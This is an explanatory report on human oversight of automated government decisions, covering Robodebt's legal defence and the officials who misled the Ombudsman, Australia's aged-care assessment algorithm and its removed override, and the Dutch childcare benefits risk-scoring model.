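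Recipients with similar debts had little chance of learning about the rulings. The AAT held first-tier welfare hearings in private, usually with only the recipient present, and did not publish the decisions. Either side could appeal to a second tier, which usually published its decisions. A recipient who had won had no reason to appeal, so a first-tier ruling against averaging could lead to a published second-tier decision only if the government appealed.

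The government let the rulings stand. After Carney's decision, DHS lawyers found no legal error to justify an appeal, and Bundy accepted at the hearings that this amounted to admitting Carney was right. In May 2018 a lawyer advised against challenging another ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. DSS, the welfare policy department, dropped an appeal in that case.

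The department's main defence was that tribunal members disagreed, which left it free to prefer the decisions that accepted averaging. An agency does have to choose between conflicting decisions, but the ones that accepted averaging had not considered the relevant legislation, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. DHS also failed to tell members hearing later cases about the rulings against it, or that it had chosen not to appeal them, which helped to preserve the disagreement it used as a defence. The Commission found that this failure breached DHS's duty to help the tribunal reach the right decision.

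Some officials suggested that DHS had avoided appeals out of concern for recipients' wellbeing. An appeal can be hard on someone who has just won. The Commission was sceptical, and said that in any case DHS should have weighed this concern against the question whether a whole government program was legal.

The Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced the AAT. It must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, it can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions that most other members must take into account. Kyrou thought that under these rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a panel decision by settling the case.

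The reforms also restored the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how agencies make decisions. The government had cut the Council's funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. In May 2025 the Council decided to inquire into the review of social security decisions, according to its *Social security issues paper*.

### What the Ombudsman received in 2017

Unlike the tribunal, the Ombudsman could examine the scheme as a whole and publish what he found. Louise MacLeod, a senior official in his office, proposed an investigation in January 2017 in response to press coverage and feedback from outside groups. That April, Richard Glenn published a report on how the online system worked, how DHS had planned it and how well the department had explained it to recipients. He did not decide in the report whether a debt could lawfully be based on averaged income.

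DSS's lawyers had already advised on that question in 2014, when they warned about averaging. DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the advice. DSS then obtained a second legal opinion, which defended averaging as a last resort. The Commission found that the second opinion was wrong and that a DSS official had pressured the lawyer who wrote it.

MacLeod asked DSS for the legal basis of averaging on 19 February. Four days later, a DSS official drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached. The Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to withhold the earlier one.

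DHS had separately given the Ombudsman a 2015 ministerial brief that mentioned the need for legislative change, so MacLeod asked DSS to explain. On 1 March DSS sent both pieces of advice and claimed that DHS had adjusted the original proposal to meet DSS's concerns. The Commission called this claim "plainly false". DHS had removed the references to averaging from the brief but kept the method.

Finn Pratt, the secretary of DSS, then signed a letter stating that the scheme met legislative requirements. He did not know about the 2014 advice and did not ask whether any such advice existed. Glenn gave the letter substantial weight and published it as an appendix to his report. DSS and DHS later defended the scheme by citing the report, including Pratt's letter, which made DSS's own assurance look like independent confirmation.

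DHS also worked on the text of the report. Jason McNamara, a senior DHS official, readily admitted to the Commission that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). DHS officers thought the report's contents were negotiable, and the Commission found no evidence that the Ombudsman's staff had corrected them.

The deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. From 1 March it had two conflicting pieces of legal advice and a ministerial brief that should have raised further questions. It had the power to compel answers and documents and could have sought outside legal advice. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the Commission's finding that Glenn had failed to confront a fundamental issue and that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy".

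### The section removed from the 2019 report

In October 2018 the next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, began checking whether DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations. In February 2019 he sent the department a draft report with a section on the scheme's legality. A recipient, Madeleine Masterton, had challenged her debt in the Federal Court earlier that month.

Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as secretary of DHS, asked Manthorpe to remove the section. In a letter of 8 March, she argued that it might prejudice the court case and said the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain". Five days later, Manthorpe agreed to remove the section.

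On 27 March government lawyers advised Leon in a draft opinion that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Manthorpe sent Leon the finished report two days later, without the section on legality. Leon did not tell him that the new advice contradicted her letter. The Commission found that the letter was misleading and that its real purpose was to avoid public and political scrutiny. DHS continued to raise debts based on averaged income alone until November.

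The Ombudsman's office investigated complaints about Robodebt for almost three years, but the Commission concluded that it had been unable to fulfil its role of exposing maladministration. The Commission recommended that departments and their staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman in an investigation.

### The officials' defences

Many of the people who could have stopped the scheme relied on assurances from someone else. A team leader who dismissed an officer's objection probably had no power to change the policy either, and senior officials kept saying that the system was lawful. The DHS officials who first proposed the scheme, Jayson Ryman and Scott Britton, were not lawyers. They said the department had always used averaging, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew in mid-2014 that their plan would be unlawful. Averaging had been legitimate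 where other evidence, such as confirmation from the recipient, showed that the person's income had been steady.

Leon's actions in 2018 were easier to defend than her actions in 2019. In February 2018, early in Leon's time as secretary, Musolino told her about a tribunal decision by Carney that criticised the online system. Leon requested a copy and asked whether DHS had made an error. Musolino sent the decision and replied that DHS had not. When Leon pressed her, Musolino said that a decision-maker could rely on the best available evidence and that recipients had been able to update their information. The Commission considered it reasonable for a new secretary to trust her chief counsel.

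But it rejected Musolino's legal argument because the best available evidence may still be too weak to support a decision. DHS could also have used its powers to obtain better evidence from employers.

Ministers also relied on what officials told them. Michael Keenan, who became Minister for Human Services in December 2017, received advice that the scheme's legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed its accuracy. Tudge believed that he had to carry out a Cabinet decision, and the Commission accepted that he wanted to make the system easier to use. It still found that both ministers should have done more. Tudge could have investigated the problems with averaging and raised them with a more senior minister, and Keenan had enough warning to check whether his department was acting lawfully.

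### Operation Myrtleford

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which began its investigation, Operation Myrtleford, in April 2025 and published its report in March 2026. A deputy commissioner led the work because the Commissioner had a conflict of interest. The team gathered evidence from more than 40 witnesses, including all six people referred.

| Person | Position | Royal Commission's view (2023) | Anti-corruption finding (2026) |
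|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, DHS | Acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, DSS | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, DHS | Called the legal position strong without a reasonable basis | No corrupt conduct |
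| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, DHS | Knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

Both corruption findings concern false information given to people whose job was to check the scheme: DSS officers in Withnell's case and the Ombudsman in Wilson's. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply to the Ombudsman and knowingly made misleading statements in the second.

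The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and asked only whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption, so its findings on the other four do not judge their work as a whole. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. A separate taskforce had already found that Campbell, Leon and ten unnamed public servants breached the public service's code of conduct, as SBS reported.

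The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from its investigation were also not admissible in criminal proceedings.

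## Australian aged-care assessments since 2025: a human decision-maker without an override

Since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and a home-care program called Support at Home began, Australian law has prevented the person who formally decides an older applicant's home-care funding from choosing a different level from the one an algorithm has calculated. Robodebt staff, by contrast, averaged incomes because their department told them to, without a lawful basis.

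Much of the evidence comes from government user guides for assessors, and from emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. Officials also explained the system to a Senate inquiry, and the trade press reported their answers. Accounts from assessors and applicants come mostly from news sites, some of which openly oppose the tool.

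### From the interview to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) combines a long questionnaire with an algorithm. An assessor visits or phones the older person and records their health, mobility, memory and circumstances, using whichever of 11 clinically validated tests are relevant. Officials told the Senate inquiry that a complex assessment could take up to three hours and that assessors did about 24 percent of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

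Once the assessor finalises the answers, the algorithm works through three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the regression equations, a kind of statistical formula, used in the third.

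The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for both. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

Assessors can also type notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, an official responsible for home support, told the inquiry that the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. An assessor who notices something the set questions don't cover can therefore use it to improve the plan, but not to raise the funding.

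### What the delegate decides

The assessor's recommendation goes to an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care. In a comprehensive assessment, the delegate must be someone other than the assessor. Under section 78 of the Act, the delegate decides the funding level but must follow the criteria and methods in the Rules. Section 81-10 of the Rules defines who belongs at each level, and the department interprets it as allowing no ongoing level other than the algorithm's result. In its talking points for the eve of the launch, the department wrote that the result "must be accepted by the assessor".

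The software still has an override button. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* says that the button can move a person to a different ongoing level, but that assessors must not use it that way. They may use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programs, such as restorative or end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor use of the button and raise improper overrides with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. Sterz and colleagues' term "pseudo-option" does not quite fit, because the button can change a person's ongoing level even though assessors are not allowed to use it for that.

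Suppose the algorithm places a woman at level 4 and her assessor believes she needs level 6. If the answers are accurate, the assessor has nothing to correct. A delegate who reads the whole file and agrees with the assessor can adjust individual services in the woman's plan but cannot select level 6. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) says that if a delegate disagrees with a recommendation, the person does not get approval for that type of care. The delegate can therefore reject level 4 as too low, but the woman would then have no approved level.

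At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Atkinson called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the algorithm's result was not the assessor's decision. The assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person.

Delegates can prevent a wrong result by catching data-entry errors, such as a missing diagnosis, but this check cannot help someone who is assigned the wrong level despite correct answers. Officials could not tell the inquiry how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

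### How assessors lost the override

Development of the IAT began in 2020. In a small trial in 2022, assessors used it with actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, which the department used to build the algorithm.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department. It mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought such a system should run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. The scope of its review did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

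Officials told the Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024. Asked who had made it, Greg Pugh, the senior official in charge of home support, said only that it was "made by government". HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reported that the department was still telling assessors in a May 2025 guide that they could accept or adjust the tool's results. If the officials' dates are right, the government had decided to remove that power a year earlier.

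The department's emails show that in mid-October 2025 staff were still working out how to explain the override. The assessment manual that restricted the override was due out on 31 October, the day before the new system started.

### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. The number of these requests is the only regular measure of disagreement with the tool.

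| Date | Requests since 1 November 2025 | Finalised | Result changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | 414 | 2 | Not reported |
| Around March 2026 | About 800 | 181 | 24 |
| Early June 2026 | 989 | 606 | 132 |

The January figures come from a statement by the opposition MP Anne Webster, published in The Mallee (2026), and the March figures from officials' evidence to the Senate inquiry. The June figures come from Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, which also reports that the old system received 170 requests in 2024–25. Monthly requests had since risen roughly tenfold.

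The department had finalised 606 requests by June. It upheld the original decision in 92 and changed it in 132. Applicants withdrew another 215, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. When the department ruled on the decision itself, it changed the result about 59 percent of the time.

That percentage is a poor guide to the tool's overall error rate, because people with the most obvious mistakes had the most reason to complain. The government expected about half a million assessments in 2026, so fewer than 1 percent of people asked for a review, though some of the others may have been too ill to object. The figures also combine results that changed because someone corrected an answer with results that changed for another reason.

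### Consistency against clinical judgement

The government's main argument is that assessors used to have too much discretion. Pugh told the inquiry that people with similar needs had received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 percent of approvals were for the highest of the four old funding levels, but the share reached 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Recipients had also accumulated $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh cited as evidence that some had received more than they needed.

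The regional gap is large enough to support his concern, although some areas may have had frailer applicants. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people who cannot find a care worker also leave funds unspent. An algorithm always assigns the same level to the same answers, but assessors may record the same person differently, and any flaw in the formula affects everyone who gives the same answers.

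The department also argues that humans remain central because assessors supply the information. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that "the algorithmic output can be entirely wrong" even when the input is right, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has made a similar argument to the department's, saying there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. Baum and Laux would call that person part of the process rather than its overseer.

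Critics also doubt the tool's accuracy. An article in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests, and that no studies show how well such combined assessments predict the services people later need. Errors in different tests can also cancel out, so the argument is a good reason to measure the tool's accuracy but doesn't show that it is poor.

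HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that some assessors resigned because they did not want to rubber-stamp decisions they considered harmful. It also quotes the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine calling the tool "unsafe". Lynda Henderson, a former carer who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, said the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

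Australia's Human Rights Commissioner and Age Discrimination Commissioner listed the reported ban on overrides among their concerns in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). They called for effective human oversight, transparency and accessible review, but did not propose a particular form of override.

The ban on overrides also deprives the department of information relevant to the government's own argument. If assessors could override the algorithm and had to give written reasons, the department could see which kinds of applicants they thought the algorithm misjudged, and whether some assessors were unusually generous. Without overrides, it has to learn about bad results from complaints.

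### Corrections and the escalation pathway

The government made several narrower changes in 2026. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help.

Until 29 June, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it, and an older person with a wrong answer on file had to request a formal review, which could take up to 90 days. Delegates can now send each assessment back once, with notes on the answers that need checking. The assessor amends them, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees both results.

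Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the IAT, called the change "a potential workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The change makes clerical errors faster to fix, but the woman in the example above would remain at level 4 because her answers were already correct. It may also tempt an assessor who wants a higher level to reconsider borderline answers until the algorithm assigns it.

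The escalation pathway goes further and covers people whose complex conditions the IAT cannot properly assess. The government announced the pathway in July, Parliament legislated it in October, and it is due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor can advise that the IAT is unsuitable, and if a departmental delegate agrees, the department can use what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach", according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

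For the first time since the launch, an assessor's judgement could then lead to an ongoing funding level that the algorithm did not produce. But the assessor can only advise, and the department, which is also responsible for the algorithm, decides whether the tool was unsuitable. An assessor who thinks an ordinary applicant's level is too low still cannot change it. Rae said escalation and override were "importantly different". The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the pathway but wanted more detail on how people could appeal.

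### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the override bill

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the IAT in April 2026 and published a report on 26 October. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had launched the tool without a meaningful risk assessment and had not followed two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on transparency and independent auditing.

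The department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a result from that information. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received wrong ones.

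The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The government accepted six of the report's ten recommendations, but not this one. Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle". He defended the new system as fairer and faster, with a median wait of less than a month for an assessment.

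In an interim report in late November, a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, adds that an override would not fix the scoring that produces the wrong results.

Earlier in 2026, Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change a result that their clinical judgement shows to be wrong, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Under the bill, anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believe the tool's result was wrong. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has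 passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, but gives no date for the vote. The government has instead commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

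## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: checking claims without knowing why they were flagged

Dutch childcare benefit caseworkers could approve, adjust or reject a claim, but nobody told them why software had picked it out for checking. Australian aged-care assessors have nearly the opposite problem, because they know what went into a person's assessment but cannot change the resulting funding level.

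In the childcare benefits affair, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money they had already spent on childcare. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The risk classification model, a self-learning system that scored claims for likely error or fraud, was one of several causes.

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the tax authority's own documents and statements. The fullest investigation is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, completed in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The regulator's investigators visited the tax authority twice, questioned staff and obtained eight versions of the model's scoring table. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris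 van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament with more than seventy attachments, adds detail about how staff used the scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the same system under human rights law. Amnesty took its description of the model mainly from the regulator, so its report does not independently confirm the regulator's account.

### From application to risk score

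About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. It reimburses up to 96 percent of childcare costs for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, and parents pay the rest. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, pays the money in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents who have received too much must repay the difference.

Paying before checking helps families who could not otherwise afford the fees, but it also makes fraud easier. In the best-known case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians had been pressing Toeslagen to fight fraud since 2011, and the "Bulgarian fraud" increased that pressure.

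A hypothetical single mother on a low income leaves her two children with a childminder near her work, 15 kilometres from home. In March she reports that she needs more hours. Toeslagen's main computer system recalculates her benefit and prepares a draft decision. Once a month, the system turns the waiting drafts into formal decisions and releases the payments. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the risk classification model scored the drafts just before this monthly step.

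The model used several dozen indicators, including the type of childcare, its distance from the home, the family's income and existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the number and age of the children. Staff proposed most of the indicators in 2013. The model then learned from thousands of past claims which indicators separated correct claims from incorrect ones, what thresholds to use (a distance of 10 kilometres, for example) and how much weight to give each indicator. A small personal contribution often carried a lot of weight, because caseworkers had found more errors in the claims of parents who paid little themselves.

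This produced a scorecard, a table that assigned points to each answer. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1, and a claim needed unfavourable points on several indicators to score high. The mother in the example might get unfavourable points for her income, her low contribution, the distance to the childminder and the lack of a partner, though none of these is an error.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the 100 highest-scoring claims each month went to caseworkers. According to Toeslagen, however, staff in principle checked all claims above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring claims below that. How far down the ranking the checks went also depended on how many caseworkers were free.

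Every few months, Toeslagen retrained the model with new examples of correct and incorrect claims, producing a new scorecard. Staff sometimes added or removed an indicator. Amnesty describes the system as learning "independently and autonomously", which exaggerates how freely it changed.

The greater danger was that Toeslagen retrained the model on caseworkers' results for flagged claims, so a caseworker who wrongly recorded a claim as incorrect could raise the model's risk scores for similar claims. Staff also added some randomly selected claims, which would have reduced this effect without removing it.

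### The nationality indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals counted as Dutch. Toeslagen included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without a Dutch passport. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of this indicator scored 8 points and the other minus 1. Toeslagen's director said lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. People whose nationality was missing or unknown also received 8 points.

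The indicator was also a poor test of entitlement, because a German parent registered with a Dutch municipality can qualify, as can a Ghanaian parent with a valid residence permit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that Toeslagen could have used an indicator for lawful residence, and concluded that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling, arguing that scoring people by nationality to look for fraud treats them differently by ethnicity.

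The regulator had trouble establishing even that the indicator existed. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator in writing that nationality played no part in selecting claims for extra checks. Toeslagen's director withdrew that statement in April 2019. The indicator had been removed six months earlier, because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

Toeslagen examined how well the model worked technically and what it brought in, but the Ministerie van Financiën concedes that nobody thought hard enough about the results as a whole until late 2019. An analysis of the 1,000 highest scores then showed that the model disproportionately selected low-income, single and non-Dutch parents, and parents who used many hours of childcare. Some of this follows from the benefit's design, which pays the most to the poorest families, but the ministry could not rule out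 bias.

Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the caseworkers for a backlog of objections and complaints. It formally shut the model down in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. The management team approved the privacy impact assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

### What the caseworker saw

When a flagged claim arrived, the caseworker could see the information the parent had entered. They could check the claim without contacting the parent, phone the parent with questions, ask for documents by letter or invite the parent to a service desk. If everything was in order, they released the claim for payment.

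Caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in writing that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". The Ministerie van Financiën later added that caseworkers did not know the score either. Amnesty reports the same finding, citing the regulator. All of these accounts rely on information from the tax authority, which had little reason to invent a fact that reflected badly on it.

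Amnesty International calls the model a "black box", a term that covers two different problems. The Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022) defines a black box as an AI system so complex that nobody can fully reconstruct how it reached a result. The scorecards do not fit that definition well, because they listed the indicators and the points for each. Someone with access to a scorecard could have told the caseworker that the mother's claim had scored high mainly because of the distance and her small contribution. The model was a black box to the caseworker because Toeslagen did not pass that information on.

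Toeslagen's next selection method supports this reading. In September 2021 it decided to test the method on 500 housing benefit claims. The method selected claims with specific oddities, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The caseworker knew which oddity had triggered the selection and told the applicant.

Selection affected families before a caseworker opened the file. New applicants waited one to several months for their first payment. According to the ministry's letter, parents with an existing claim kept receiving the old amount while Toeslagen held back the increase, so Amnesty's statement that selection led immediately to a suspension of benefits is too broad. The mother in the example would have had to pay for her extra hours herself, or do without them, because of a score that no one had yet examined.

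### How a check without reasons becomes a search for faults

If the caseworker knew that the claim was flagged because the childminder was 15 kilometres away, she could ask the mother why she chose that childminder. The mother might explain that she worked near the childminder, and a letter from her employer could settle the matter. If the caseworker doesn't know why the claim was flagged, she has to compare all of it with the legal requirements, and any mismatch becomes a possible explanation for the flag.

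The chance of finding something grows with the number of things checked. Suppose a claim has to meet 20 requirements, and that an honest parent has a 3 percent chance of a paperwork defect on each, independently of the others. A check of one requirement finds a defect 3 percent of the time. A check of all 20 finds at least one in

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent

of claims. The caseworker may find an unsigned page in the childcare contract even though the model flagged the claim for its distance. The model then seems to have been right, and the claim joins the examples of incorrect claims that Toeslagen uses for retraining.

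A caseworker who does not know why a claim was flagged cannot tell the parent what to prove and can only ask for documents in general. The Ministry of Finance acknowledges that Toeslagen wrongly adjusted benefits when parents did not send the documents or when it failed to record them properly, and that it lost evidence.

There is a reasonable case for hiding the score, but hiding it works only if caseworkers cannot guess that it was high. A caseworker who sees "0.93" may assume that the claim is bad and read everything in that light, which is automation bias. Laboratories often withhold earlier results from examiners for the same reason. Toeslagen's caseworkers knew that software had sent them the claim because it looked risky, so they had the suspicion without the facts they needed to test it. Researchers have since run experiments with Dutch civil servants to measure how strongly such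 a flag influences a reviewer.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to look for faults. Amnesty International, drawing on a parliamentary investigation, reports that the authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Clearing a claim recovered no money. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry into Dutch fraud policy, found that such "business cases" encouraged agencies to look for fraud where none existed. These findings describe pressure on the organisation, but they do not show how often it changed a particular caseworker's decision.

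### CAF 11 and the fraud signals list

People often describe the affair as the work of a discriminatory algorithm, but many families got into trouble by other routes.

The tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) in 2013 to find people who organised benefit fraud for others. It mostly looked at childcare agencies. In the CAF 11 case, the team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 Toeslagen stopped the benefits of parents who used it. Officials had selected these parents because of their link to the agency, without using their risk scores.

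Parents who sent in evidence often could not find out what was missing. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in a 2017 report whose title called for "fair play" instead of "power play". In November 2019, a government advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner put the number of families at about 300 and found that Toeslagen had been institutionally biased against them. Its final report in March 2020 found similar treatment in other CAF cases.

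Some of the team's other work relied on nationality more directly than the model did. In 2014, after a fraud signal about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, Toeslagen requested data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. It also requested data on 363 Bulgarian applicants in a separate case. Amnesty describes the Ghanaian case as an investigation of all 6,047 people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens documented a database query about them, which is discriminatory in itself but does not mean that Toeslagen examined every claim.

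The fraud signals list was a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Until February 2020, staff across the tax authority used it to record suspicions of fraud, many of them unverified, and could consult it when they dealt with the same person later. It contained about 270,000 people, not all of them childcare benefit recipients, because it also covered income tax and other benefits. Being listed did not always have consequences.

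| Route | How a family came under suspicion | Known number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | High score in the monthly run | About 100 a month | Claims sent to a caseworker |
| CAF 11 | Used a suspected childcare agency | 232 to about 300 | Families in the group |
| FSV | A member of staff recorded a suspicion | About 270,000 | People on the list, for any tax or benefit |

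No one has established how much of the total harm came from the model. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims of the affair, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of at least €30,000. If Toeslagen sent 100 childcare claims to caseworkers in each of the roughly 80 months in which it used the model, it checked about 8,000 claims. That would be less than a fifth of the number of parents who came forward, even if every check had harmed a different family.

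The calculation could be too low, because the figure of 100 comes from one employee and Toeslagen may have checked more claims in some years. The routes could also overlap, since a parent whom the model flagged might also have used a suspected agency and appeared in FSV. The Ministerie van Financiën says that the people with the highest scores closely resemble those it now compensates. That could be because the model caused much of the harm, or because several harsh practices affected the same poor families.

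The interior ministry stressed in a 2022 letter that many factors led to the affair and that Amnesty had concentrated on algorithms. Amnesty had itself described the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal. All of these routes were so destructive because of the rule that applied once an official found a fault.

### The all-or-nothing rule

Under the all-or-nothing rule, parents who could not show that they had paid the full cost of childcare lost the right to any benefit for the year, and Toeslagen reclaimed everything it had paid them. A late or incomplete contribution, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, was enough for a parent to lose the whole benefit.

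Suppose that childcare costs €15,000 a year and a low-income mother receives a benefit of €14,400, or 96 percent of the cost. She should pay the remaining €600 but pays only €500, so the childminder receives €14,900. Toeslagen could have reduced her benefit in proportion to that amount, and she would have had to repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €14,400. The table compares her with a high-income parent who also pays €100 too little.

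| | Low-income parent | High-income parent |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare costs | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Own contribution due | €600 | €10,000 |
| Own contribution paid | €500 | €9,900 |
| Repayment under a proportional rule | €96 | €33 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €14,400 | €5,000 |

The parent with less money has to pay back almost three times as much for the same shortfall. Toeslagen also refused to let parents pay in instalments if it had labelled them fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, because it assumed, without checking, that they had acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence. The mother would have had to pay €14,400 at once. According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

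The rule defeated the stated purpose of the risk classification model, which Toeslagen's director said was to catch errors before parents built up large debts. Correcting a wrong income figure in March does save a parent from repaying nine more months of excess benefit. But the Ministerie van Financiën admits that the checks themselves often led to large repayments, because a small mistake could have large consequences for a parent's entitlement.

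The data used to train the model counted a claim as incorrect whether the parent had invented a child or paid €100 too little. Low-income parents had the smallest contributions to childcare costs, and the model gave a small contribution a lot of weight. It therefore tended to send caseworkers the families for whom a minor error would cost the most.

### Whether the law left caseworkers a choice

Toeslagen maintained that the law required the all-or-nothing rule, and the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the rule for years. A parent who appealed could therefore expect to lose, however small the unpaid amount, whereas Robodebt recipients had a good chance of winning an individual appeal.

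On 23 October 2019, the Council of State ruled that Toeslagen could set the benefit in proportion to what a parent had actually paid and had to consider the consequences for the parent before reclaiming money. The statute had not changed, but the court now read it as allowing discretion, which it had previously said the law did not. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

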